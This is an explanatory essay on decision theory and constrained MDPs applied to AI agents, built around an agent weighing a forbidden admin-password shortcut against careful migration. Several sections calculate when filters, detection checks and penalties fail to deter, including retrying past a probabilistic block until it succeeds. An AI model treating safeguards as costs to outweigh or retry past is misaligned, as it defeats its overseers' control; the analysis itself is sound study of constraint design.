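# How external constraints change an AI agent's options and its rational choices

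## Options, payoffs and the points where a constraint acts

An AI agent is a program that works on a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages, without a person choosing each one. An external constraint is anything outside the agent that limits what it can do or changes the consequences of its actions. Examples include missing permissions, command filters, spending caps, fines, auditors and supervisors with a stop button. Some constraints remove an action, while others leave it available but lower its expected payoff. The two kinds can produce the same behaviour for a long time and then different behaviour when the stakes change. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, supplies most of the vocabulary for distinguishing them.

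### A decision problem and its parts

The standard theory needs three inputs, as Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, points out: options, probabilities and utilities. An option is something the agent can settle on by deciding, and all the options open to it at one decision form its action set. The probabilities express the agent's beliefs about what would follow from each option. The utilities are numbers for how much it values each outcome. The expected utility of an option $a$ is the average utility of its possible outcomes $o$, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

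$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability the agent gives to $o$ assuming it takes $a$. A rational agent, in this sense, takes an option with the highest expected utility. Causal decision theorists instead use the probability that taking $a$ would lead to $o$. The two versions differ mainly when something correlated with the choice, such as a prediction of it, also affects the payoff. Because the probabilities are the agent's own, a safeguard it knows nothing about cannot change its choice, though it may change the result.

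Consider an agent that has to move a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. It has four options, with these expected utilities when no constraint is in place:

- take a forbidden shortcut, which means copying everything with an administrator's password and skipping the checks: 10
- migrate the records carefully: 7
- ask a human what to do: 6
- stop: 0

Each number may be an average over uncertain outcomes. For example, the careful migration could have an 80% chance of finishing on time, worth 8, and a 20% chance of finishing late, worth 3, which averages to 7. As things stand, the agent takes the shortcut. A prohibition on the shortcut makes no difference unless it changes one of the three inputs.

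Real tasks take many steps and are usually modeled as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has states (nothing copied, half copied, done), the actions available in each state, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after each action), and rewards that depend on what happens. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward.

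When other parties also make choices, an agent's best response is the choice with the highest expected utility given what the others do. The shortcut is the agent's best response to an auditor who never opens the logs. An equilibrium is a set of choices, possibly randomised, in which each party's choice is a best response to the others. If checking the logs takes the auditor little effort and the auditor gains a lot by catching a shortcut, it is not an equilibrium for the agent to take the shortcut and the auditor not to look, because the auditor would do better by looking.

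### Where a constraint can act

A constraint can act on three parts of the model. It can change the action set, as when an engineer deletes the tool that performs the shortcut. It can change what an attempt leads to, as when the database sometimes rejects the administrator's password. Or it can change what the outcome is worth, as when a penalty follows a successful shortcut. In an MDP, these are changes to the actions, the transition probabilities and the rewards.

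With some numbers for the strength of each constraint, and a failed attempt worth 0, the shortcut comes out like this:

| Constraint | What it changes | Value of going for the shortcut | The same, if success were worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is gone | Action set | no such option | no such option |
| A block that holds in 60% of attempts | What an attempt leads to | 4 | 8 |
| A certain penalty of 4 | What the outcome is worth | 6 | 16 |

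In the third column, every constraint leads the agent to migrate carefully, for a payoff of 7, so an observer who sees only its behaviour cannot tell which constraint is in force. If the value of the shortcut doubles, the agent without the tool still migrates carefully, but the agent facing the block or the penalty attempts the shortcut.

Deleting the tool is a restriction because it removes an option without changing the beliefs and payoffs attached to the others. The block and the penalty have an incentive effect, meaning they change the expected value of an option that remains available. This is less obvious for the block than for the penalty, because the block could equally be described as removing the shortcut 60% of the time. Which description is right depends on what counts as an option.

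### What counts as an option

Hedden gives an example against the naive view that options are the acts an agent can perform. Jane, a hiker, comes to a fast creek that reaches mid-thigh. She is able to ford it, and fording would be better than looking for an easier crossing or turning back, but she seriously doubts that she can. If fording counts as one of her options, the formula weighs its outcomes on the assumption that she fords the creek, which includes getting across. An outcome in which she tries and fails therefore gets probability zero, however likely she thinks it is.

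The same fault would make the migration agent ignore the block. If the action set contains completed acts, "migrate by the shortcut" means that the agent has completed the migration that way, so the block did not hold. The option is therefore worth 10 however often the block holds, whether 60% or 99% of the time.

For Hedden, an option must be something the agent can do and believes she can do, and any two agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. He supports the last requirement with the case of Twin Jane, who is mentally identical to Jane but, unlike Jane, cannot ford her creek. If options depended on actual abilities, Jane ought to ford the creek and her twin ought to go home, though neither could work this out from what she knows. We would also have to predict that the two would act differently despite having identical minds.

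Hedden's solution is that options are decisions. Jane chooses between deciding to ford, deciding to go upstream and deciding to turn back. The possibility of failure then counts against deciding to ford, as it should. This also limits what an agent can choose in a task with many steps. In one of Hedden's cases, a professor would do best to accept an invitation and write the article, but believes that after accepting he would procrastinate and never write it. He can choose only a present decision, and the best one is to decline. Similarly, a migration agent that expects to abandon the careful method halfway may be unable to ensure, by deciding now, that it migrates carefully to the end, even if that would be the best policy.

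The view depends on an agent's own mind determining its decisions. Hedden draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, without committing to it, that you can decide to do anything unless you believe the decision would be ineffective. A Frankfurt demon is a hypothetical being that watches an agent's brain and intervenes just before the agent makes a certain decision. This is a problem for the view because the demon's presence is not a fact about the agent's mind. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality do not apply to an agent disrupted in this way.

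Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, finds that reply hard to believe. In Koon's example, a man can invest his savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper, but a guardian angel would rewire his brain before he could decide to jump. He buys the tickets and the angel never has to act. Koon thinks we can surely still criticise him for not investing. Hedden later limited the exemption to demons that block the choice that looks best to the agent, and Koon answers with an imp that blocks only the investment. Jumping into the woodchipper would still be a worse choice than buying the tickets, so rationality still applies to the remaining options.

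Koon also gives a more general argument that options depend partly on the world outside the agent. For any agent at any moment, there could be a duplicate with exactly the same mental state who is about to die, for example under a bus she has not seen. Making a decision takes time, so the duplicate cannot make one and has no options. If mental duplicates must share their options, then nobody ever has any. Koon therefore rejects that requirement. He proposes that options are exhaustive combinations of atomic movements. Each combination specifies exactly what the agent does, over a short interval, with every muscle or mental faculty under her conscious control.

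Koon acknowledges that this account has drawbacks. It makes the number of options very large, although he suspects that any account does so once its details are filled in. It also allows agents to be wrong about what their options are. A man who freely buys lottery tickets, falsely believing that he could have invested instead, has on this account taken his best option and escapes criticism.

The argument from the doomed duplicate seems to succeed against the strict form of Hedden's demand, but it does less damage to Hedden's account as a way of predicting choices. Koon himself expects that a Twin Jane who believes she can cross the creek will try and fail. To predict what an agent will try, we need to know what options it believes it has. An engineer who wants to know what can actually happen also needs to know the agent's real abilities.

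In *What are our options?*, Schwarz considers a quiz show contestant who can raise his hand to bet that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, but isn't certain that he did. If we describe the contestant's option as "raising my hand, Caesar having crossed the Rubicon", he cannot lose the bet. Schwarz concludes that no option may entail a fact that the agent neither controls nor is certain of. Completing the shortcut entails such a fact, that the block will fail, so it is not an option for an agent that is unsure whether the block will fail.

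A description vague enough to satisfy this rule may be too vague to distinguish one option from another. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz, 2020) borrows an example from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, in which a marksman chooses, in effect, among thousands of slightly different ways of holding his rifle. These have to be different options, but there are not thousands of descriptions that he could be certain of fulfilling. Schwarz thinks that treating the options as decisions does not help much, since the marksman does not know in such detail what he has decided either.

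So Schwarz gives each internal state that steers the agent's behaviour a bare label, rather than a description, in the agent's probability model. The agent then learns what tends to follow from each label. He takes the idea from robotics. When a robot sends its motors the command for moving left, it might assign an 80% chance to moving left and 20% to staying put, because there may be a glass wall or a slippery floor. If it learns that the floor is slippery, it might change both probabilities to 50%. The command is still the same option, but the robot should expect different results from it. MDPs already treat actions this way.

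Schwarz's model also has a problem with demons that can intervene before a decision is made. Suppose you suspect that a demon will strike you down if it detects that you are about to decide to turn left. This seems like a reason not to decide to turn left. But if you do make the decision, the demon has not stopped you, so the probability of the strike given the decision is zero and the threat has no effect on the calculation. This is the same fault Hedden found in completed acts, but applied to decisions. Schwarz is inclined to set such cases aside and apply decision theory only to agents with full control over their decisions.

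### Attempt and execution

These disputes leave intact the distinction between an attempt, which the agent can settle by deciding, and its execution, which also depends on external conditions. Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, argue that anyone who tries to try to do something thereby tries to do it. Trying therefore cannot fail in the way that fording a creek can, which makes tryings good candidates for options. It does not follow that an agent can always try. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, gives counterexamples to the classical theory in which agents may be unable even to try, and proposes evaluating conditional policies instead of ordinary actions.

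With most blocks, an agent that is unsure whether the block will hold can still decide to take the shortcut, as Hedden's account requires, and can still send the command, as Schwarz's requires. The block lowers the value of the attempt from 10 to 4 but leaves the agent's action set unchanged. Koon's account probably gives the same answer for a software agent if its smallest movements are the commands it issues, because a downstream filter does not stop the agent from issuing them. The accounts give different answers for a monitor that reads the agent's internal state and interrupts it before the decision forms. That monitor behaves like the demon, and an expected utility calculation over decisions has no good way to represent it.

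Deciding and trying also differ when the agent is certain that the block will hold. On Bratman's account, an agent cannot make a decision it believes would be ineffective, so a block that was an incentive effect at 60% becomes a restriction at 100%. Holguín and Lederman argue that an agent can still try when it is certain to fail. For example, someone can push as hard as possible against a brick wall, sure that it will not move, to show shareholders how strong it is. On their view, the agent can attempt the shortcut however strong the block is, and an attempt that is certain to fail has whatever value the failure has. The agent will not bother if that value is 0, but it might try if the error message contains something useful.

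## Removing an option

Removing a tool that an agent was not going to use should not change what the agent does. The formal version of this idea is contraction consistency, which requires that an option that is best in a set stay best in any smaller set that still contains it. Economists also call this property alpha or Chernoff's condition. If the migration agent would take the shortcut when it has all four options, it should still take it after an engineer removes the option of asking a human.

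### Contraction consistency

An expected-utility maximiser automatically satisfies the condition if the expected utility of an option does not depend on which other options are available. Let $B$ be a subset of $A$ that contains the option $a$.

1. If $a$ is best in $A$, then $EU(a) \geq EU(b)$ for every $b$ in $A$.
2. Every option in $B$ is also in $A$, so $EU(a) \geq EU(b)$ for every $b$ in $B$.

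For the same reason, removal alone cannot make a lone agent better off. The best option in part of a set cannot be better than the best option in the whole set:

$$\max_{b \in B} EU(b) \leq \max_{a \in A} EU(a)$$

When an option is deleted, the agent loses value only if that option was the best one, and the loss is the difference between it and the best remaining option. The migration agent therefore loses 10 − 7 = 3 if the shortcut is deleted and 0 if the option of asking is deleted. These losses are based on the agent's own estimates, so an agent that overrates the shortcut may get better results without it.

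In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) consider a decision maker who picks exactly one option from every subset of a finite set. For this decision maker, contraction consistency is necessary and sufficient for a single ranking to explain all the choices. If an agent's choices violate it, no fixed ranking of the options as we have described them can explain those choices.

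### A test for restrictions

One can test whether a constraint only removes an option by ranking the agent's options by their expected utilities before the constraint, crossing out the removed option, and comparing the result with the agent's actual ranking under the constraint. If the remaining options are in a different order, the constraint did more than remove an option.

In the running example, removing the shortcut leaves careful migration (7) ranked first, asking (6) second and stopping (0) last. An agent passes the test if it now migrates carefully and would ask if it could not migrate. If the agent asks a human even though it could migrate, something has lowered the value of migrating or raised the value of asking.

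Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the ranking of the remaining options can stay the same even when their payoffs change. For example, if the company deletes the tool and also charges a fee of 1 for everything else the agent might do, including stopping, every remaining payoff falls by 1 but the ranking doesn't change.

It may also be hard to find out how the agent ranked the remaining options before the deletion. While the shortcut is available, the agent always takes it, so its choices don't show how it ranks migrating against asking. Contraction consistency doesn't constrain what an agent picks once its favourite is gone, so a tester who can observe only the agent's choices should delete an option the agent was not going to pick. If removing the option to ask makes the agent give up the shortcut, it has clearly violated contraction consistency.

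Removing an option can change how the agent ranks the remaining ones because the agent learns something from the removal, because other parties respond to it, or because an earlier step was worth taking only if it could lead to the removed option.

### Removals that carry information

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, retell an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A customer sees steak and fish on a menu and orders fish. The waiter then says that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the customer switches to steak. In his experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails, and he wants steak only if the restaurant is good. Removing those two dishes from the menu would therefore lead him to choose fish over steak, even though he doesn't want to eat frog's legs or snails. His tastes stay the same, but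 the menu changes how likely he thinks he is to get a good steak.

Something similar can happen to the migration agent. The agent might take the missing shortcut as a sign that the company has begun to lock down the old database, which would slow any migration. If this raises the chance of finishing late from 20% to 50%, the value of the careful migration (8 if on time, 3 if late) falls from 7 to

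$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 3 = 5.5$$

and the agent asks a human instead. Had it known that engineers retire such tools on a fixed schedule, the same deletion would have left the ranking alone. Whether a deletion is a pure restriction therefore depends partly on why the agent thinks it happened. An agent that never knew about the tool draws no conclusion from its absence.

### Removals that other parties respond to

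Losing an option can be an advantage when other people or agents are involved. The economist Thomas Schelling, who discusses this idea in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, said of bargaining that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The scientific background to the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics gives the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops.

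The following payoffs show how this can work. The general's payoff comes first and the enemy's second.

| General's plan | Enemy attacks | Enemy holds off |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, and retreat over the bridge if attacked | 2, 5 | 5, 2 |
| Stay, and fight if attacked | 1, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Accept the enemy's terms | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

While the bridge stands, the general would rather retreat from an attack (a payoff of 2) than fight it (1). He can announce that he will fight, but the enemy can work out that he would retreat if attacked. The enemy therefore attacks if the general stays, because attacking gives the enemy 5 rather than 2. The general foresees this and accepts the terms, for a payoff of 3.

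Once the bridge is gone, an attack leads to a fight, which is worth 0 to the enemy. The enemy can see that the bridge is gone, so it holds off, and the general gets 5 by staying. He gains 2 by losing an option he was not going to use. The constraint fails the restriction test, because accepting the terms used to rank above staying to fight (3 against 1) and now ranks below it (3 against 5). The gain depends on what the enemy knows. If the general burns the bridge in secret, the enemy still attacks, and accepting the terms is still best.

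Myerson notes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten credited Schelling with first pointing out the strategic importance of commitment, which means fixing a policy in advance so that others can rely on it. The argument also applies to external constraints, because the general who burns his own bridge would face the same payoffs if a flood had carried it away. For example, the owner of the new database may insist on approving every change made by an agent that holds an administrator's password. If the owner waives that requirement for an agent without the password, the careful migration might rise in value from 7 to 11, which is more than the shortcut was worth.

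### Removals later in a task

A lone agent's ranking can also change without any new information, if the deleted option was one it expected to need later. Here is the migration task again, with the shortcut already gone and the careful option split into two stages:

- start the careful migration
  - 80% chance: finish on time, worth 8
  - 20% chance: fall behind schedule, and then either
    - take extra time and finish late, worth 3, or
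    - leave the records half copied, worth −5
- ask a human, worth 6
- stop, worth 0

An agent that falls behind would take the extra time, which is why starting the migration is worth 7. Now the company sets a hard deadline that rules out extra time. Starting the migration is worth

$$0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times (-5) = 5.4$$

and the agent asks a human at the outset. Its first decision offers the same three options as before, but their order has changed.

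The deadline still counts as a restriction if we treat whole policies as the options. Without the deadline, "migrate, and take extra time if necessary" was worth 7, asking was worth 6, "migrate, and leave the records half copied if late" was worth 5.4, and stopping was worth 0. The deadline removes the policy worth 7 and leaves the rest in the same order. So one constraint can be both a restriction on policies and an incentive effect on the first step. Treating policies as the options suits an agent that can settle its later behaviour by deciding now, which Hedden's procrastinating professor could not do.

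Removing actions from a long task can also prevent an agent from learning how much reward they lead to. In reinforcement learning, an agent estimates this by trying actions. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, points out that a learner barred from an action in some state throughout its training may end up with a worse policy than it would otherwise have found. In one example, an agent on a four-by-four grid may move right only immediately after two moves up, so it never tries moving right in the lower two rows. A rule against two moves right in succession does less damage, because an agent barred from moving right from a square can still do so when it reaches that square by another route.

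Chen therefore makes whether an action is removed depend on how the agent reached the state. The agent may then be able to try every action at some point in training and learn the policy that would be best without the rule, while always obeying the rule. Chen gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this, but checking it requires a known environment with no randomness.

Some constraints limit policies directly. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, studies alignment training, in which a vendor fine-tunes a language model towards values such as safety and honesty. Park models its effect as a limit on how far users can move the probabilities of the model's recommendations away from a baseline, whatever they write in the prompt. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. If there are two possible recommendations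 and the model favours one with baseline probability $p_0$, making the other equally likely requires a distance of

$$\frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1}{4p_0(1-p_0)}$$

This threshold is 0.51 when the baseline is 90% and 1.61 when it is 99%. A tighter limit rules out policies that usually give the less favoured recommendation, so no prompt can make it the usual answer, though both recommendations can still appear in a single run.

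Park also tested an open-weight model before and after alignment training. The aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it legitimate reasons to. In a separate task, models ranked the stakeholders in a business decision, and alignment shifted the priorities implied by their rankings. Both versions ranked the same stakeholders, so lost options cannot explain the shift. By the restriction test, alignment training does more than remove options, as we should expect of a constraint that changes the agent itself.

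### Agents that misread the menu

So far we have assumed that the agent knows which options it has. Kops and Tsakas (2026) drop this assumption in *Choice via AI*. In their model, an AI agent faces a menu $S$ but perceives a possibly different menu $I(S)$, and picks the option it likes best from $I(S)$. It may therefore overlook real options or choose one that isn't available. For example, a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation, and the AI, which has a broader idea of economics than the user, recommends one from a political science journal.

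The model's only assumption about the misreading is monotonicity: if every option in $S$ is also in $T$, then every option in $I(S)$ is also in $I(T)$. Adding real options can therefore add to the options the agent perceives but cannot remove any.

Kops and Tsakas show that a set of choices fits this model if and only if it satisfies a condition they call No Shifted Cycles. Suppose an agent picks $x$ from a menu, then picks $y$ when options are added. It must have perceived $x$ in the smaller menu, and by monotonicity it also perceived $x$ in the larger one, so it prefers $y$ to $x$. The condition rules out the agent also switching from $y$ to $x$ when some other menu grows, since that would show the opposite preference. It also rules out longer cycles, such as switching from $x$ to $y$, from $y$ to $z$, and from $z$ back to $x$ as menus grow.

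If the migration agent misjudges which options it has, deleting the shortcut may not have the intended effect. The agent may still believe the shortcut is available and call a tool that no longer exists. The deletion then works like a block that never fails and that the agent does not know about. Or the agent may overlook the careful migration and think it can only ask or stop. It then asks, which looks as if its ranking of the options has changed, although it still prefers to migrate.

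Monotonicity makes the second explanation testable. If the agent fails to perceive careful migration among the three remaining options, it must also fail to perceive it when it is the only option. Because the agent's perceived menu is never empty, it would then try to choose something unavailable. If it migrates carefully instead, overlooking that option cannot be the explanation.

The same reasoning distinguishes misreading from the customer's inference in the restaurant. Taken alone, his switch from fish to steak fits the misreading model, since he could have overlooked the steak on the short menu. But he would presumably order steak if there were only steak, and fish if there were only fish. Adding fish to the steak-only menu then moves him from steak to fish, while adding the other three dishes to the fish-only menu moves him from fish to steak. These two switches violate the condition.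 More generally, a monotonic agent that never perceives anything outside the real menu must read every menu correctly, because it reads each one-option menu correctly and, by monotonicity, still perceives that option in every larger menu that contains it.

Even when an agent's choices satisfy the condition, they may not fully reveal its preferences. In one of Kops and Tsakas's examples with three options, we can infer from the choices that the AI prefers $x$ to $y$, but not where it ranks $z$. An AI's preferences could therefore differ from a user's even if all its recommendations match what the user wants.

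A stronger assumption, double monotonicity, requires that one perceived menu is a subset of another exactly when the same is true of the real menus. The choices then reveal the preferences completely, but the agent may still mix up the labels of the options. An agent that consistently takes $x$ for $y$, $y$ for $z$ and $z$ for $x$ satisfies the assumption. In Kops and Tsakas's example, such an agent picks an option that isn't on the menu for four of the seven possible menus.

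The paper is theoretical, and Kops and Tsakas offer its results as a benchmark for experiments on real agents. Monotonicity is probably the assumption most likely to fail in those experiments. An agent that misses items when a list gets long violates it, because adding real options makes the agent overlook others.

### Irrational or badly described

Some menu-dependent choices look irrational. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives the example of someone who chooses apple pie over brownies, but chooses brownies on hearing that there is also chocolate mousse. If pie is better than brownies, adding mousse to the menu should not change that.

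Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we cannot judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a guest thinks it rude to take the only fruit of its kind. He takes a pear from a tray with several pears and one apple, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Unlike the restaurant customer, he has learned nothing about the quality of the food from the options on offer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the guest's choice as a case of menu-dependent criteria and the customer's as a case of menu-dependent information.

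Both cases become consistent if we describe the options more fully. The guest prefers one of several apples to a pear, but a pear to the only apple. The customer chooses between lotteries over good and bad dishes, and the menu affects the odds. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, develop a version for norms. It first removes the forbidden options and then requires consistent choices from the rest. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms when the temptation is strong enough. For example, someone who loves mangoes and has not had one for five years may well take the last one.

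This way of restoring consistency can be too easy. If the description of every option includes the entire menu, no two menus share an option, so contraction consistency cannot be violated. Kalai and colleagues find a similar problem with explanations that use different rankings for different menus. With $N$ options, $N-1$ rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices. They suggest that an explanation is more meaningful when it needs fewer rankings, and the restaurant customer's choices need only two. But the count can mislead, because explaining the choices of someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine takes about $\log_2 N$ rankings, or four for a list of 16 wines, though he may simply believe that the cheapest is undrinkable.

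In an online discussion, *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, one participant goes further in defending menu-dependent choice, claiming that it is physically impossible to offer someone a menu without giving away information, so no real chooser will satisfy the axiom. Another replies that a chooser's preferences still satisfy it at any fixed state of knowledge. These claims are compatible because the two-line proof holds beliefs fixed, while actually removing an option may change them.

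Bhattacharyya and colleagues side with Sen. We can redescribe the guest's options correctly only if we already know that he cares about politeness. An observer can conclude that an agent's choices are incoherent only if the description of the options includes everything the agent cares about. This seems right, but an observer can still have grounds for calling an agent irrational, because we can often test a proposed explanation of its choices. If the migration agent asks a human because it took the missing tool as a sign of trouble, it should go back to migrating carefully once we convince it that the deletion was routine. If it accepts that, still expects to finish on time with 80% probability, and asks anyway, then either it cares about something that the payoffs of 7 and 6 leave out or its choices are incoherent.

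## Blocks, penalties and budgets

In the migration example, the shortcut is worth 10 and the careful route 7. A constraint that leaves both available changes the agent's choice if it reduces the value of trying the shortcut by more than 3 relative to the careful route. How strong a block, penalty or budget must be to do this depends on details that are easy to overlook, such as what the agent can do after a failed attempt.

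### How often a block has to hold

Suppose a filter blocks the shortcut with probability $q$, and let $F$ be the value of the agent's best course of action after a block. Going for the shortcut is then worth $10(1-q) + Fq$. This is more than 7 as long as

$$q < \frac{3}{10 - F}$$

| What the agent can do after a block | $F$ | The shortcut is worth trying if |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the task is over | 0 | $q$ is below 0.3 |
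| Migrate carefully at an extra cost of 1 | 6 | $q$ is below 0.75 |
| Migrate carefully at no extra cost | 7 | $q$ is below 1 |

A block that holds in 60% of attempts therefore deters the agent in the first case but not in the second, where an attempt is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6. The first case is also less common than it seems. If the agent can still ask a human after being blocked, asking is worth 6, so the threshold is again 0.75.

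In the third case, a filter returns an error and lets the agent continue without penalty. If the filter blocks 99% of shortcuts, it doesn't deter the agent, which tries the shortcut in every task and succeeds in 1% of them. A log full of blocked attempts is then poor evidence that the agent is determined to take the shortcut, because without a penalty it will try even when doing so raises its expected payoff by only 0.03.

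The 1% figure applies if the agent tries only once per task. If it can retry the shortcut without penalty and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, then 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of success. Penalizing blocked attempts may not prevent this. With a penalty of 1 per block and $q = 0.6$, one attempt is worth making, and so is each later attempt if a block gives the agent no information about the next one. The agent keeps trying until it succeeds, after 1.5 blocks on average, for an average payoff of 8.5, so the filter only delays the shortcut. A filter that rejects the same command every time doesn't have this weakness, unless the agent can find a different command that does the same thing.

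### Penalties and false alarms

Now suppose that the shortcut always works, but a check catches it with detection probability $d$. The agent keeps the benefit of the shortcut and loses $L$ if the check catches it, so the shortcut is worth $10 - dL$. The careful route is at least as good if

$$dL \geq 3$$

A loss of 12 with a detection probability of 0.25 is enough, as is a loss of 6 with a probability of 0.5 or a loss of 300 with a probability of 0.01. The economist Gary Becker's theory of crime and punishment starts from this trade-off between the size of the penalty and the probability of detection. If the check also undoes the shortcut, a caught agent loses the 10 as well as the 12, and the required detection probability falls to 3/22, or about 0.14.

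Real checks also flag agents that have done nothing wrong. Let $f$ be the false alarm rate, here the chance that the check flags a careful migration. The careful route is then worth $7 - fL$, and it is at least as good as the shortcut if

$$(d - f)L \geq 3$$

Deterrence depends on how much more likely the penalty becomes when the agent breaks the rule. With a loss of 12 and a false alarm rate of 10%, the check must catch 35% of shortcuts, rather than the 25% needed without false alarms. If it flags careful migrations as often as shortcuts, even a very large penalty won't deter the agent from taking the shortcut.

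This condition compares only the shortcut and careful migration, but the agent can also ask a human, which is worth 6 (assuming that the check never flags an agent for asking). At a false alarm rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 12, careful migration is worth 5.8, so the check deters it as well as the shortcut. A larger penalty would lower its value further. For the agent to migrate carefully, the penalty must be at least $3/(d-f)$ and at most $1/f$, which is possible only if $d$ is at least four times $f$. For example, if a check catches half of all shortcuts and flags a tenth of careful migrations, the penalty must be between 7.5 and 10.

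### Limits on averages

Companies often tolerate occasional rule-breaking. Suppose this one allows an average of 0.2 shortcuts per migration. If the agent takes the shortcut with probability $x$, its expected payoff is $10x + 7(1-x) = 7 + 3x$, and $x$ can be at most 0.2. The agent therefore does best by taking the shortcut 20% of the time, for an expected payoff of 7.6. If it couldn't randomise, it would have to migrate carefully every time, for a payoff of 7.

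The shadow price of a limit is how much the best attainable value rises when the limit is loosened by one unit. Here it is 3, since every extra 0.01 of allowance adds 0.03. It falls to 0 once the allowance reaches 1, because the agent can then take the shortcut every time.

The general model is the constrained MDP. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, describes it as an MDP with several reward functions. The agent maximises the expected total of one, $r_0$, and has to keep the expected total of each of the others above a threshold:

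$$\max_\pi V^\pi(r_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi(r_i) \geq \theta_i \text{ for each } i$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $V^\pi(r)$ is the expected total of reward $r$ under it. In the example, $r_1$ is −1 for each shortcut and the threshold is −0.2.

An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that never randomises and is best from every starting state. Neither property is guaranteed once a constraint is added, a result that Szepesvári credits to a book by Eitan Altman. In Szepesvári's example, an agent starts in a left or a right state, and only the first step counts. The agent must maximise a main reward while keeping the average of a second reward at 0 or above. Starting on the right earns 1 on both rewards. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. If the agent always starts on the left, it has to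 stay there. If it starts on the left 60% of the time, it should stay with probability 1/3, because its starts on the right raise the average of the second reward enough to let it move in the other cases. The best policy on the left therefore depends on how often the agent starts on the right.

Szepesvári notes that randomised policies can be hard to defend in practice, since people want decisions they can reproduce and explain. But insisting on a deterministic policy can reduce performance by as much as the whole difference between the best policy and the worst, and can make it hard to find out whether any such policy satisfies the limits. If randomisation is allowed, the problem is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. Its unknowns are the discounted shares of time that the agent spends on each action in each state, and both the objective and the limits are linear in these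 shares.

Checking whether a policy without randomisation can meet the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. The proof uses the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. The points become states, the links become actions, and the agent receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves the start. With $N$ points, such a route returns to the start every $N$ steps, which determines its total reward. Finding a policy that earns the required total then means finding such a route.

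### Why a fixed price cannot replace the limit

It is tempting to replace the limit with a charge equal to the shadow price. The Lagrangian, the standard tool for optimising under constraints, combines the payoff and the limit using a price $\lambda$ for each unit of violation:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, \lambda) = 7 + 3x - \lambda(x - 0.2)$$

No fixed penalty makes the 20/80 mixture the only optimal policy. The agent does best by always taking the shortcut if the penalty is below 3, and by never taking it if the penalty is above 3. At exactly 3, the terms in $x$ cancel and every policy gives 7.6, so the mixture is optimal, but so is taking the shortcut every time.

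Szepesvári calls the mistake the scalarization fallacy, because it tries to combine several rewards into a single number. He explains it by treating the constrained problem as a game in which the agent picks $x$ to maximize the Lagrangian and an opponent then picks $\lambda$ to minimize it. If $x$ exceeds 0.2, the opponent can lower the Lagrangian without limit by raising $\lambda$. If $x$ is below 0.2, the opponent sets $\lambda$ to 0 and the agent gets less than 7.6. The agent therefore chooses 0.2. If $\lambda$ is fixed at 3, the opponent cannot respond, so the agent no longer has a reason to choose that mixture. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors, any strategy breaks even against an opponent who always plays at random, but only random play is safe against one who can adjust.

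*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds the same gap in a monitoring task. Some reward weights lead to policies that break the constraints, and another choice gives the agent the same reward in every state, so every policy is optimal. *ReLOAD* (2023) points out an exception for extreme limits. If the company allows no shortcuts at all, any penalty above 3 produces the right policy.

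Szepesvári's remedy is to keep adjusting the penalty while the agent learns, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is below the limit. In his simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, the policy settles on the right mixture if the penalty adapts faster than the policy. If the policy adapts faster, it keeps swinging between the extremes. He had not seen a complete analysis of the method, but the simulation suggests that if a company revised its penalty once a month and the agent adapted every day, the agent might take only shortcuts for months and then take none for months.

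A charge that rises with the agent's rate of shortcuts, $x$, would also work. If the company charges $7.5x^2$, the payoff $7 + 3x - 7.5x^2$ has its only maximum at $x = 0.2$. But this charge depends on the agent's whole policy, so nobody can calculate it from a single migration.

If we treat whole policies as the options, the limit is a pure restriction, like the hard deadline on the migration, while the price has an incentive effect. The best achievable payoff is the same under both, but the set of policies that achieve it differs.

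The limit is hard to enforce because a single run can't show how likely the agent was to take a shortcut. An agent that keeps exactly to the limit takes an average of 20 shortcuts in 100 migrations, with a standard deviation of 4, and it takes more than 20 in over 40% of such batches. A company that punishes every batch with more than 20 will often punish a compliant agent, which gives the agent a reason to stay well below the limit.

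### Limits and Bellman's principle

Bellman's principle of optimality holds in ordinary MDPs, which means that whatever state the agent has reached, the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal from there. This makes it possible to solve a long problem by working backwards from the end, and to judge an agent's choices without knowing how it reached its current state.

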